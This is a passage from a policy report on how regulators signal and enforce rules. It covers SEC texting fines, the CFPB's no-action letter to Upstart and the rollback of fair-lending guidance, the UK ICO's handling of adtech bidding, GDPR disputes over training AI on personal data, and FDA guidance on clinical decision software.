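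Firms that had already paid got nothing back. Several asked the SEC to revise their settlements to match the easier terms later firms had obtained, and it refused (Holland & Knight, 2025). At least one has taken its challenge to a federal appeals court. The SEC has also left the rule unchanged despite industry requests to change it. It kept pursuing Arete while dropping many other contested lawsuits from the previous administration. It kept this charge even when it amended its complaint in April 2025, which would have been a convenient time to drop it.

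Like the SEC, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, has penalized firms. It fined one broker-dealer $750,000 in January 2026 over unrecorded messages. It has also barred an individual from working for any member firm, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

A broker could reasonably conclude that the present SEC is unlikely to bring a case solely over a failure to keep texts. It would still be a mistake to stop keeping them, because FINRA might act first, the SEC might add the charge to a fraud case, and a later commission could look back at today's messages as the Gensler commission looked back at those from 2018.

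### How a no-action letter works

A company that wants more assurance than a speech gives can ask for a no-action letter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, issued its first in September 2017, to Upstart. Banks and credit unions use Upstart's platform to decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Its model uses ordinary credit data along with less common information, including applicants' education and employment history.

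Upstart was worried about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A model that isn't given applicants' race can still reject Black applicants more often, for instance because it takes into account which university they attended. Under the bureau's regulation at the time, this effect, known as disparate impact, could be illegal even if nobody intended it, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not meet in a less unequal way.

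To get a letter, a company must first describe what it is doing and what could go wrong. Upstart (2020) applied for a second letter by answering questions about how the product worked, its benefits and risks, how the company would limit those risks, and which laws were in doubt. It disclosed that the model used more than 800 variables and was trained on more than nine million repayment events. It acknowledged that the model might refuse or overcharge members of protected groups without sufficient business justification, and that errors in the model could leave people with loans they would fail to repay. It also promised to test for discrimination and report the results to the bureau.

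The agency then states what it will not do. In the first letter, the CFPB (2017) wrote that its staff had "no present intention to recommend" action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter applied only to the model Upstart had described, and only to one type of unsecured loan. It would last three years.

Staff could revoke the letter early for any reason, although they planned to warn Upstart first and hear its response. If Upstart broke the conditions or had given materially inaccurate facts, the letter would stop applying even if staff had not revoked it, and staff could then take action against the company for what it had already done.

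The letter made the bureau less likely to sue Upstart, but it did not bind the bureau even while it was in force. Staff also wrote that they did not intend any court or other agency to defer to it. A state attorney general or a rejected applicant could still have sued Upstart the day after the letter arrived.

### What Upstart reported

In return, Upstart gave the bureau quarterly data comparing its model's decisions with those of a hypothetical traditional model that used standard credit information and no machine learning. *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* (Ficklin and Watkins, 2019), written by two bureau officials, gives the highlights. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, and the average annual percentage rate on approved loans (the yearly cost of borrowing, including fees) was 16% lower. Applicants under 25 were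 32% more likely to get a loan. People with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, were approved about twice as often.

Upstart later gave figures by year:

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional approvals, all applicants | 27% | 44% |
| Reduction in annual rate, all applicants | 3.57 points | 4.79 points |
| Additional approvals, credit scores 620–660 | 95% | 105% |
| Reduction in annual rate, credit scores 620–660 | 5.42 points | 6.93 points |

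All these numbers came from Upstart's own simulations, which the bureau did not replicate. Upstart also built the traditional model used as the benchmark, and a weaker benchmark would make any new model look better. The results do not show how much of the gain came from the extra data and how much from machine learning.

They also leave open much of the question about discrimination. Upstart reported that approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group it tested. Suppose a traditional model approves 40 of every 100 white applicants and 20 of every 100 Black applicants. A new model that approves 25% more of each would approve 50 and 25. More people in both groups would get loans, but Black applicants would still be only half as likely to get one. Comparing the two models would show no new disparity, even though the disparity between the two groups is large.

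Something similar happened to Upstart. After nonprofit groups objected to its use of educational data, the company agreed to an independent monitor. The monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants, according to the CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025). Such disparities are not illegal by themselves. The next step was to decide whether Upstart could have met its business needs with a less unequal model, but the monitor and the company could not agree on how to judge compliance, and the monitorship ended.

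### How the letter ended

The bureau renewed the arrangement on November 30, 2020. The new letter ran for 36 months, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), and it required Upstart to notify the bureau before making significant changes to its model. That was a burden because Upstart had released nine major versions in about six years.

In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model, and the bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked the bureau to end the letter's term immediately so that it could respond quickly to changes in the market, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The bureau terminated the letter that June. Upstart had chosen the freedom to change its model over the bureau's promise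 of no action, which may already have been losing value. In May the bureau had announced that it would give less weight to its no-action program, which it said had "proved to be ineffective", according to Banking Dive.

The bureau later objected that outsiders had taken the letter for approval. Other lenders had similar models, but Upstart became a leader in the market after it received the first letter. Its shares began trading on December 16, 2020, sixteen days after the renewal, and in 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. The letter was not the only cause, since investors and banks had other reasons to like a fast-growing lender. But a bank that chose Upstart because of the letter was relying on a judgment about the model's legality that the bureau had expressly declined to make.

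In January 2025 the bureau issued a new policy meant to fix these problems. It differed from Upstart's first letter in several ways:

| | Upstart's letter, 2017 | Policy of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the promise | Staff | The bureau itself |
| Length | Three years | Two years |
| Competitors | Not included | Invited to apply, with no letter for a single firm |
| Advertising the letter | Not addressed | Forbidden |
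| Past conduct after termination | Staff could pursue it if facts were wrong or conditions broken | Protected, with narrow exceptions |
| States and private plaintiffs | Free to sue | Free to sue |

The policy lasted four months. New leadership withdrew it in May 2025, along with much else.

### Explaining a refusal when a model made it

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, at least on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, which is binding, fills in the details. In two circulars, issued in 2022 and 2023, the bureau took the position that a lender using AI could not excuse a vague explanation by saying that its algorithm was too complex to understand. The bureau also said that a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if the actual reason was different.

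On May 12, 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 documents, including both circulars. In CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), its acting director, Russell Vought, gave three reasons: the bureau wanted only guidance that reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes required, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on guidance that wasn't binding. While it continued to review the documents, the bureau would not prioritize action against companies that departed from them. In *From heavy hand to light touch*, CEI, a think tank that favors less regulation, counted one enforcement action under Vought in 2025, compared with 27 by the bureau in 2024.

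A lender could easily read too much into this, because the bureau withdrew its explanation of the duty but left the duty in place. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and noted that states and other federal agencies could still enforce consumer finance law. Private plaintiffs can too, and the NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. Courts don't have to follow a withdrawn circular, but a judge may still find its reasoning persuasive.

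The bureau went further on disparate impact and changed the regulation. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau first stopped using the theory in its supervision and enforcement. In April 2026 it published a final rule, effective July 21, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the rule's three main changes, none of which removes the duty to explain a refusal. The Federal Trade Commission, whose jurisdiction partly overlaps the bureau's, ended its own disparate-impact enforcement in August (Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Disparate-impact liability was the main risk for which Upstart had sought protection, and the bureau now says federal credit law does not create it.

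The statute has not changed, and courts may read it differently. In October two nonprofit groups sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn parts of the new rule (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). State law also matters. In 2025 Massachusetts settled with a student lender, partly over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* cites that settlement in advising lenders that the risk has moved to states and private lawsuits.

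Some lenders evidently agree. In September the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushed lenders toward race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association would have little reason to pay for a lawsuit if it expected nobody to enforce the rule.

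### Model-risk guidance without generative AI

Bank supervisors have their own guidance on models, meant mainly to keep banks sound. A bank can lose money or mistreat customers if a model is wrong or is used for the wrong purpose. Since 2011, supervisors had expected banks to document their models, have them independently tested, and monitor their results. The guidance also affected companies that sold models to banks. Upstart told the CFPB in 2020 that it managed its model in line with existing guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the guidance.

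On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank supervisors replaced that guidance. The new version still recommends testing, monitoring and governance, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, adds that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The supervisors expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that supervisors can still criticize poor risk management if it leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

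Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) are out of scope. The supervisors called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and said they planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI. Their definition of a model still covers a statistical model that predicts loan defaults, as Upstart's does, but not a language model that reads an application and recommends a decision.

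American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, complained that bankers would have to work out many concerns about AI for themselves. The guidance's exclusion of language models matters less than it seems, since even the models it covers now face only recommendations. But the exclusion does not release banks from their other duties. A bank that lets a language model decide on loans still has to operate safely and give rejected applicants the actual reasons, which may be difficult if its staff cannot tell why the model rejected them.

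## Data protection: online advertising auctions and AI training on personal data

The SEC fined banks over unrecorded messages without first warning the whole industry. By contrast, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, publicly called common practices in online advertising unlawful in June 2019, but more than two years later it still had not penalized anyone for them. Companies that train AI models on personal data from the web have had less consistent signals. Some European regulators have ordered them to stop or fined them, others have let them go ahead, and EU governments now want to write the practice into law.

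### How an advertising auction spreads personal data

When someone opens a news site, the site may auction the advertising space on the page while it loads, a process called real-time bidding. The site uses cookies (small files stored on the visitor's device) and similar tools to collect details about the visitor, the device and the visit. It sends these details in a "bid request" to an advertising exchange, which passes the request to companies that bid for advertisers. Each bidder checks whether the visitor belongs to an audience its clients want to reach, sometimes adding data from other sources, and makes an offer. The highest bidder's advertisement then appears on the page, and the whole process finishes within about a tenth of a second.

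A bid request usually contains the visitor's location, device type, IP address and identifying codes, according to the ICO's *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019). It can also include categories such as "Mental Health" or "Infectious Diseases", which describe the page or the visitor's supposed interests. One visit can send this data to hundreds of companies, although only one wins the auction. Nothing technical stops the losing bidders from keeping the data. The industry relied on contracts to prevent that, which the ICO considered inadequate unless someone checked that companies complied.

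Few people knew how the auctions worked. In a survey of 2,300 people for the ICO, 63% found it acceptable for advertising to pay for free content. After an explanation of the auctions, the figure fell to 36%.

Two sets of rules apply. The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) require a site to get consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device for advertising. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept its own version of after Brexit, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. That basis can be consent or, among others, "legitimate interest", which a company can claim without asking anyone if it has a legitimate purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and can show that its interests are not outweighed by the rights and interests of the people concerned. Legitimate interest is not enough for sensitive data,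 such as information about health, religion or politics, and companies need explicit consent to use such data in advertising.

### Unlawful, but without a penalty

On September 12, 2018, Jim Killock, director of the campaign organization Open Rights Group, and Michael Veale, lecturer at University College London, complained to the ICO about the auctions. They named the two organizations that together set the main technical standards, Google and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body.

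Nine months later the ICO largely agreed with them in its report. It concluded that companies were collecting even ordinary personal data unlawfully, because many claimed a legitimate interest when PECR required consent. They were also using sensitive data unlawfully, because nobody was obtaining explicit consent.

The ICO was much vaguer about what would happen next. It wrote that the report "isn't guidance" and was not a legally binding decision. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said in the foreword that there would be a further industry review in six months, but near the end of the report the ICO wrote that it "may" carry one out. It expected companies to have fixed the problems after an "appropriate period of time", but did not say what would happen to those that hadn't.

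The ICO gave several reasons for moving slowly. The market was extremely complex, the industry had already begun some reforms, and many smaller publishers were financially fragile. It also wanted to see how companies reacted to each step before taking another.

The six months ended in December 2019. The Upper Tribunal's *James Killock and Michael Veale v ICO* (2021) records what followed. In January 2020 the ICO wrote that engagement with the industry would not solve every problem and that formal action might be necessary. On May 7, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it paused the investigation, saying it did not want "to put undue pressure on any industry". When the complainants asked how long the pause would last, the ICO replied that the law did not require it to tell them. In August it closed their complaint but still intended to resume the wider investigation, which it did in January 2021.

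The ICO set no end date for the pause, which came after it had let its own six-month mark pass. A company that had spent money on compliance in 2019 had reason to question whether the spending had been worthwhile.

The complainants thought so too. In Open Rights Group's *Data regulator ICO fails to enforce the law*, published in January 2020, Killock objected that the ICO was accepting gradual improvements with "no actual date for compliance". Johnny Ryan, who then worked for the browser company Brave, had written the expert report behind the complaint. In *Response to the ICO's blog on regulating adtech*, he, Killock and Veale cited emails from August 2019 in which the ICO told the industry that more changes to its consent system were unlikely to solve the problems with security and sensitive data. They said the plans that the ICO welcomed five months later were more changes of that kind.

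The ICO's caution made sense at first. Hundreds of companies might handle the data from one auction, so fining any one of them would have changed little, and a sudden ban could have hurt publishers who had no other income ready. But the fragility of publishers does not explain why the ICO took no formal action against Google or the IAB. Neither was fragile, and a change to their technical standards would have affected nearly every auction at once.

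### The complainants go to a tribunal

In October 2020 Killock and Veale asked a tribunal to make the ICO take up their complaint again. The ICO had told them the complaint's outcome was that it had "assisted and informed" the regulator's broader work. They argued that this was not an outcome, because the ICO had neither upheld nor rejected the complaint.

The Upper Tribunal ruled against the complainants in November 2021. It accepted that they had made a genuine complaint about their own data, which the ICO had disputed. But it held that Parliament had given it power only over procedural failings, such as ignoring a complaint or missing a deadline for reporting progress. It left the merits to the ICO, as the expert regulator, and said that anyone who thought the ICO had broken the law could go to the High Court. According to Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, the tribunal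 held that the ICO's decision to stop handling the complaint was itself an outcome.

Open Rights Group's *Our Adtech challenge* points out that this leaves the two sides unequal. A company that the ICO penalizes can challenge the substance of the decision in the tribunal, while a person whose complaint leads to no action has to bring a more expensive case in the High Court. The campaigners did not appeal, partly because the industry-wide investigation they wanted had resumed.

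The tribunal never considered whether the auctions were lawful, so the ICO's 2019 finding stood. But companies estimating their risk of a penalty had learned that it would be very hard for outsiders to force the regulator to act.

When the ICO resumed its investigation in January 2021, it promised audits, formal demands for information and, eventually, published findings, according to ITPro's *ICO restarts AdTech probe following threats of legal action*. By April 2023 it had begun the audits, but *Digital advertising state of play in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, found no indication of when or whether a final report would appear. In September 2024 the ICO reprimanded but did not fine the bookmaker Sky Betting and Gaming for sharing visitors' data with advertising companies before the visitors could refuse.

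### What the industry changed

By the time of the 2019 report, many advertising companies had stopped claiming a legitimate interest and begun asking for consent, although Digiday's *‘We expect to see change’* noted that some had not. The British branch of the IAB drew up an action plan. In *IAB UK comment on ICO’s latest update*, its head of policy, Dennehy-Neil, described its talks with the regulator as constructive. Most of this work concerned how websites ask for permission. Belgium's regulator found that even the permission system was defective, and in February 2022 it fined IAB Europe €250,000 over the framework that many cookie banners use.

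British websites changed most once the ICO started checking them one by one. In January 2025 the ICO (2025) announced that it had reviewed the UK's 200 most popular sites and raised concerns with 134 of them, and that it would now review the top 1,000. By December, 979 of the 1,000 passed its tests, 415 without intervention and 564 only after the ICO contacted them (ICO, 2025). The ICO sent letters first, then opened investigations into sites that did not respond, and issued just 17 preliminary enforcement notices, which warn of formal action.

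The FDA's letters about missing trial results had a similar effect, but the ICO's figures are better evidence in one respect, because the ICO tested every site in the group, including those it had no reason to suspect. It plans to keep testing. Tim Capel, an ICO director, said it did not want sites to go back to their old habits "because they think it will go under the radar".

However, the ICO tested only whether a site set advertising cookies before the visitor had made a choice, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the site respected a refusal. It did not check what happened to the data of visitors who accepted. A site can pass all three tests and still send those visitors' details to hundreds of bidders, which is the problem the ICO itself had said consent systems were unlikely to fix.

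### The ICO's present policy on consent

While the ICO was working to fix cookie banners, it was also preparing to relax the consent rule behind them. In July 2025 it asked for views on letting publishers show some low-risk advertising to people who had not consented (ICO, 2025). It planned to publish a statement in early 2026 listing activities "unlikely to trigger enforcement action". This announced forbearance would let companies try out new kinds of advertising while the government worked on a permanent exception to PECR.

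IAB UK welcomed the softer approach. The campaigners at Open Rights Group complained in *ORG response to ICO call for views* that the regulator had not said which practices it was considering exempting, so nobody could judge the risk.

The ICO reported back in May 2026 with *Our advice to government on potential changes to online advertising rules* (2026). It recommended dropping the consent requirement for some advertising based on the page a person is reading, and keeping it for advertising that tracks people over time. It did not mention the promised statement on enforcement. It wrote that "nothing has changed at this stage" and that companies must keep following the existing rules.

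Meanwhile, Parliament had passed a law in 2025 that multiplies the maximum fine under PECR by 35, according to Rijo's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2026). The law still requires consent for advertising cookies, though it exempts some cookies that measure a site's audience. In November 2026, the ICO added in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) that the same consent and data protection rules apply to advertising in chatbots and to campaigns run by AI agents.

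The May 2026 advice is meant to help less intrusive competitors of the auctions that the ICO condemned in 2019. It would not legalize the auctions themselves. Under PECR, an advertiser needs consent whether it tracks a person across the web for months or shows a boot advertisement beside an article about hiking, so it gains little by choosing the less intrusive method. That is a more defensible reason for changing the rule than widespread noncompliance.

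### Four duties that AI training strains

Developers of large language models collect enormous numbers of web pages, many of which contain names, opinions, photographs or accounts of someone's illness. The GDPR applies to this material even when it is publicly available. Developers have trouble meeting four of the regulation's requirements.

AI developers need a legal basis for training on personal data. Consent is impractical, because a developer that copies the web has no way of contacting most of the people mentioned on it. Nearly all developers therefore claim a legitimate interest, the basis that the ICO ruled out for advertising auctions. They have a better argument than the advertisers did, since a language model learns from text in bulk and its developer usually has no interest in any particular person. But people who posted on a forum in 2009 could hardly have expected this use,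 and they cannot object to it if they don't know about it.

Using sensitive data is harder to justify, because a legitimate interest alone is not enough. The GDPR makes an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. That exception may cover a woman's blog post about her own cancer, but not her neighbor's post about it.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but chatbots generate false statements about people. In 2024, the Austrian privacy organization noyb complained that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that its developer, OpenAI, said it could not correct the error. The next year, noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children.

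Finally, people can often demand that a company erase their data. A company can delete a row from a database, but training spreads a web page's influence across billions of numbers inside the model. The developer can leave the page out of its next model or block certain answers, but removing every trace from an existing model may require expensive retraining.

### What the European regulators left open

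The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed some of these problems in a December 2024 opinion requested by Ireland's regulator. The opinion was the closest thing to a common European position, but it settled less than companies had hoped.

The Board accepted that a legitimate interest could justify training a model. A developer would still have to pass the usual three-part test, and national regulators would decide case by case whether it had. The Board listed measures that would count in the developer's favor, such as leaving out certain websites or giving people an easy way to object, but it did not say how much was enough. It also declined to treat every model as anonymous. A model would fall outside the GDPR only if the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, even by accident, was insignificant.

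The Board did not analyze the rules on sensitive data, although any large collection of web pages will contain some. A developer could therefore follow everything the Board wrote about legitimate interest and still break the law on sensitive data.

The Board also said that regulators could fine a company that had trained a model unlawfully, and could even order it to delete the model. But if the company later made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR would no longer apply to the model's operation. The company might then be liable for how it trained the model but still be free to sell it.

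### Italy, Ireland and Cologne

Italy's regulator, the Garante, was the first to act. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing among other things the lack of a legal basis for training. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with more information for users, an age check and a form for objecting to training. The Garante had also told OpenAI to base its training on either consent or legitimate interest, so even the strictest regulator in Europe was willing to consider training without consent.

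In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training without a proper legal basis, for poor transparency, and for other failings that included not reporting a data breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine, which was the best-known European penalty for training a language model. The court annulled it a year later, three years after the original order.

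Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) matters more for most developers, because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In June 2024 Meta was about to start training AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. Meta paused at the DPC's request, and the DPC then asked for the Board's opinion. In April 2025 Meta returned with clearer notices and a simpler objection form. The DPC made further recommendations, then let training begin on May 27. It asked Meta to report that October on how well the safeguards were working.

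The DPC had been tougher with X, which began using public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, without such a pause. In August 2024 the DPC took X to the Irish High Court, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected from Europeans over about three months. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

The regulator had not tried to stop Meta, but a German consumer organization did, through private enforcement in court. On May 23, 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused an injunction, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts. The posts were already public, Meta had taken steps to remove direct identifiers, and users had had time to object. The court reasoned that the prohibition on using sensitive data about other people would take effect only when the person concerned asked Meta to remove it. That reading favors developers and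 is open to challenge, because someone who does not know that a friend's post is in the training data will never ask. The judgment came in urgent proceedings without a full trial, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point for every EU country.

Still, Meta now had something better than a regulator's silence. A court had examined its plan and given reasons for allowing it.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

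Four European regulators have imposed heavy fines on Clearview AI, totaling nearly €96 million. The American company copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and built a search engine that lets police identify a stranger from a picture. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not complied. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

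Clearview was not known to have paid any of its EU fines by October 2025, when noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria. The company argues that European regulators have no authority over it because it has no office or customers in the EU. The UK's ICO also fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal ruled the next year that the ICO lacked jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that ruling and sent the case back.

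A penalty was almost certain, but a fine that a company never pays counts as zero in Becker's formula. Clearview therefore had little financial reason to change, and it could conclude this without misreading any regulator's silence. Unlike Clearview, OpenAI, Google and Meta have European offices, customers and revenue that a regulator can reach, so losing access to the market is a serious threat to them.

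### Acceptance or delay

Regulators did not tacitly accept AI training. Within a few months of learning of the practice, Italy had ordered OpenAI to stop and Ireland had held up both Meta and X. Clearview's fines show that regulators could also act against the mere collection of data from public websites.

European data protection regulators acted too slowly and unevenly to settle how the law applies to AI training on personal data. Italy's regulator took 21 months to go from its first order to a fine, which a court then overturned. The European Data Protection Board issued its opinion more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and left the hardest questions to the national regulators that had asked for help. In the meantime, developers trained several generations of models on much the same kind of data.

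But European authorities did accept some training on personal data, mostly explicitly. The Garante allowed for legitimate interest as a legal basis in 2023, the Board agreed in 2024, and the DPC and the Cologne court applied it to Meta in 2025. Each asked for notices, safeguards and a way to object, and none insisted on consent. A developer who concluded from this that European regulators would probably not ban training was right.

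The decisions about Meta give little guidance on web scraping, which is how developers gather much of their training data. A developer who concluded from them that any training was acceptable was overgeneralizing. Meta was using posts from its own services, so it could tell its users about the plan and give them a form to object. A company that copies the web cannot notify most of the people whose data it takes.

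Enforcement also had costs other than fines. OpenAI lost about four weeks of business in Italy, and Meta started training eleven months late. In Parrillo's terms, these belong to k, the cost of a case whatever its outcome. For a company racing its competitors, an eleven-month delay may well hurt more than a €15 million fine. Anyone who looked only at fines that survived in court would have underestimated what regulators could do.

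### Writing the practice into law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which it said would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The part that postpones duties under the EU's AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part on personal data is still going through the legislature. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on October 21.

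The Council's text would let a company rely on a legitimate interest to process personal data when it develops or operates an AI system. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that developers often do this already on disputed legal ground, and that the new article would remove the dispute. People would keep a right to object. Training material could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found such data would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

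That last provision would adapt the law to the technology's limits. Developers have said since 2023 that they cannot simply erase a person from a finished model but can block certain answers, and under the Council's text, blocking would often be enough.

Commentators disagree about how much the amendment would change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder, Max Schrems, called it "a digital expropriation of Europeans", and the organization argues that the law would automatically presume that a company's interest comes first. Cornelißen reads the amendment as still requiring the company to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, because that test is part of the legal basis the article refers to. If so, noyb overstates the legal effect, but it may be right that the amendment would favor companies in practice, because a regulator who wanted to forbid a particular kind of training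 would have to explain why people's interests outweigh the company's in a use that the legislature had singled out for approval.

The change is not yet certain. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, with Germany objecting to parts of the new cookie rules. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that members of the Parliament were still far from agreement in early October.

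The spread of AI training on personal data helped make the case for the amendment. Companies began training before anyone had established that it was lawful. Regulators then disagreed about whether it was, which became a reason to ask for clearer rules. By then millions of Europeans were using the products, so banning the training would have been far harder than in 2022, and the easiest way to clarify the rules was to permit it.

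There are reasonable arguments for changing the law to permit AI training on personal data. A rule that most of an industry disputes puts the most careful companies at a disadvantage, and regulators who no longer had to argue about the legal basis could spend their time on safeguards. If training does little harm to the people in the data, a law that forbids it does little to protect them. But the fact that companies already train on personal data is evidence that training was profitable and regulators were slow, not that the harm is small. The governments would need to show that separately, and noyb complains that the Commission never assessed the effect on fundamental rights.

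The same package's treatment of cookies shows that a common practice will not necessarily become legal. Tracking people across websites is at least as widespread as AI training, and regulators tolerated it for longer, but the Council would still require consent for it. The Council would exempt some anonymous audience measurement, and the measurement of ads chosen only by the page a visitor is reading, much as the ICO has advised in Britain. But it rejected the Commission's plan to let people refuse tracking once, in their browser, which would have made the consent requirement far more effective.

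Other companies will notice which practices the law came to permit. A developer that held back from European data until the rules were clear would have lost years to competitors that did not wait, and the amendment would give it nothing for waiting. Those competitors could still face action over earlier training, because a new legal basis does not ordinarily make past conduct lawful. They could hardly claim a legitimate expectation of being left alone when regulators had given them no clear promise. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on the amendment, a developer that trains on scraped personal data is still relying on the existing GDPR, a cautious opinion from the Board and a German ruling about another company's data.

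## Medical AI software: guidance that covers more than the regulator pursues

In September 2022, the FDA issued guidance specifying which medical software it considered a medical device. The guidance appeared to cover tools that many American hospitals already used without FDA review, but the agency publicly pursued very few of them. In January 2026, it loosened the guidance and said it would not pursue some of these products.

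### When software becomes a medical device

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and many devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale. In 2016 Congress excluded software for clinicians from that definition if it meets four criteria. The table paraphrases the criteria and applies them, as the FDA interprets them, to two products: an alert in a hospital's record system that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a chatbot that reads a doctor's notes and names one diagnosis.

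| To escape regulation, the software must | Sepsis alert | Chatbot that names one diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors | Passes if it uses occasional lab results and vital signs, fails if it uses hourly readings | Passes if it reads only notes and results, fails if it reads a scan |
| Work with ordinary medical information | Passes with the same occasional results | Passes |
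| Support a health professional with recommendations | Fails, because it raises an alarm about one condition | Fails, because it gives one specific answer |
| Let the professional check the basis for each recommendation | Fails, because there is no time to check | Passes only if it explains its sources and reasoning |

Software that fails any of the four remains a device. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives sepsis alerts as an example. The agency worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which it says gets worse when they have to act quickly. The law firm Cooley's note *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA's only citation for this is a 2004 aeronautics paper.

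Small changes can alter the chatbot's legal status. If its users are patients rather than doctors, it is a device however well it explains its recommendations, because Congress's exclusion from the device definition covers only software for health professionals. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the definition if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use, even though doctors ask it for diagnoses.

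### The 2022 guidance and the sepsis alerts

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the word "recommendations" narrowly. To avoid being a device, software had to give clinicians a list of options or complete information to consider. Software that offered "a single, specific, selected output or solution" was a device, according to passages quoted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). Software that gave a risk score for a particular disease was also a device. An earlier draft had included a group of devices that the FDA would leave alone because of their lower risk, but the agency dropped it from the final version, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

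MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using sepsis tools that the FDA had not reviewed. These tools produce the kind of score or alarm that the guidance described, and they remained in routine use after it came out. No hospital publicly reported switching off its alert to comply, and the FDA announced no action against a hospital for keeping one.

A hospital using sepsis alerts had several reasons to think the FDA would not act against it. The agency's device rules fall mainly on the companies that make and sell a product. Sepsis also kills nearly 270,000 Americans a year, and an agency that forced hospitals to turn off their alerts might be blamed for the next missed case. But the FDA never said it would tolerate the alerts, and it later authorized a sepsis tool from the company Prenosis, which showed that a developer could get one through review.

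Software companies fought the guidance openly. In February 2023 an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA to withdraw it because it differed so much from the draft the public had commented on. The FDA refused almost two years later, then adopted some of what the industry wanted a year after that (National Law Review's *Stranger Things*, 2026). Another petitioner, Barbara Evans, argued that the guidance raised constitutional concerns by restricting what doctors could learn and tell their patients (Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*).

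### The few who got letters

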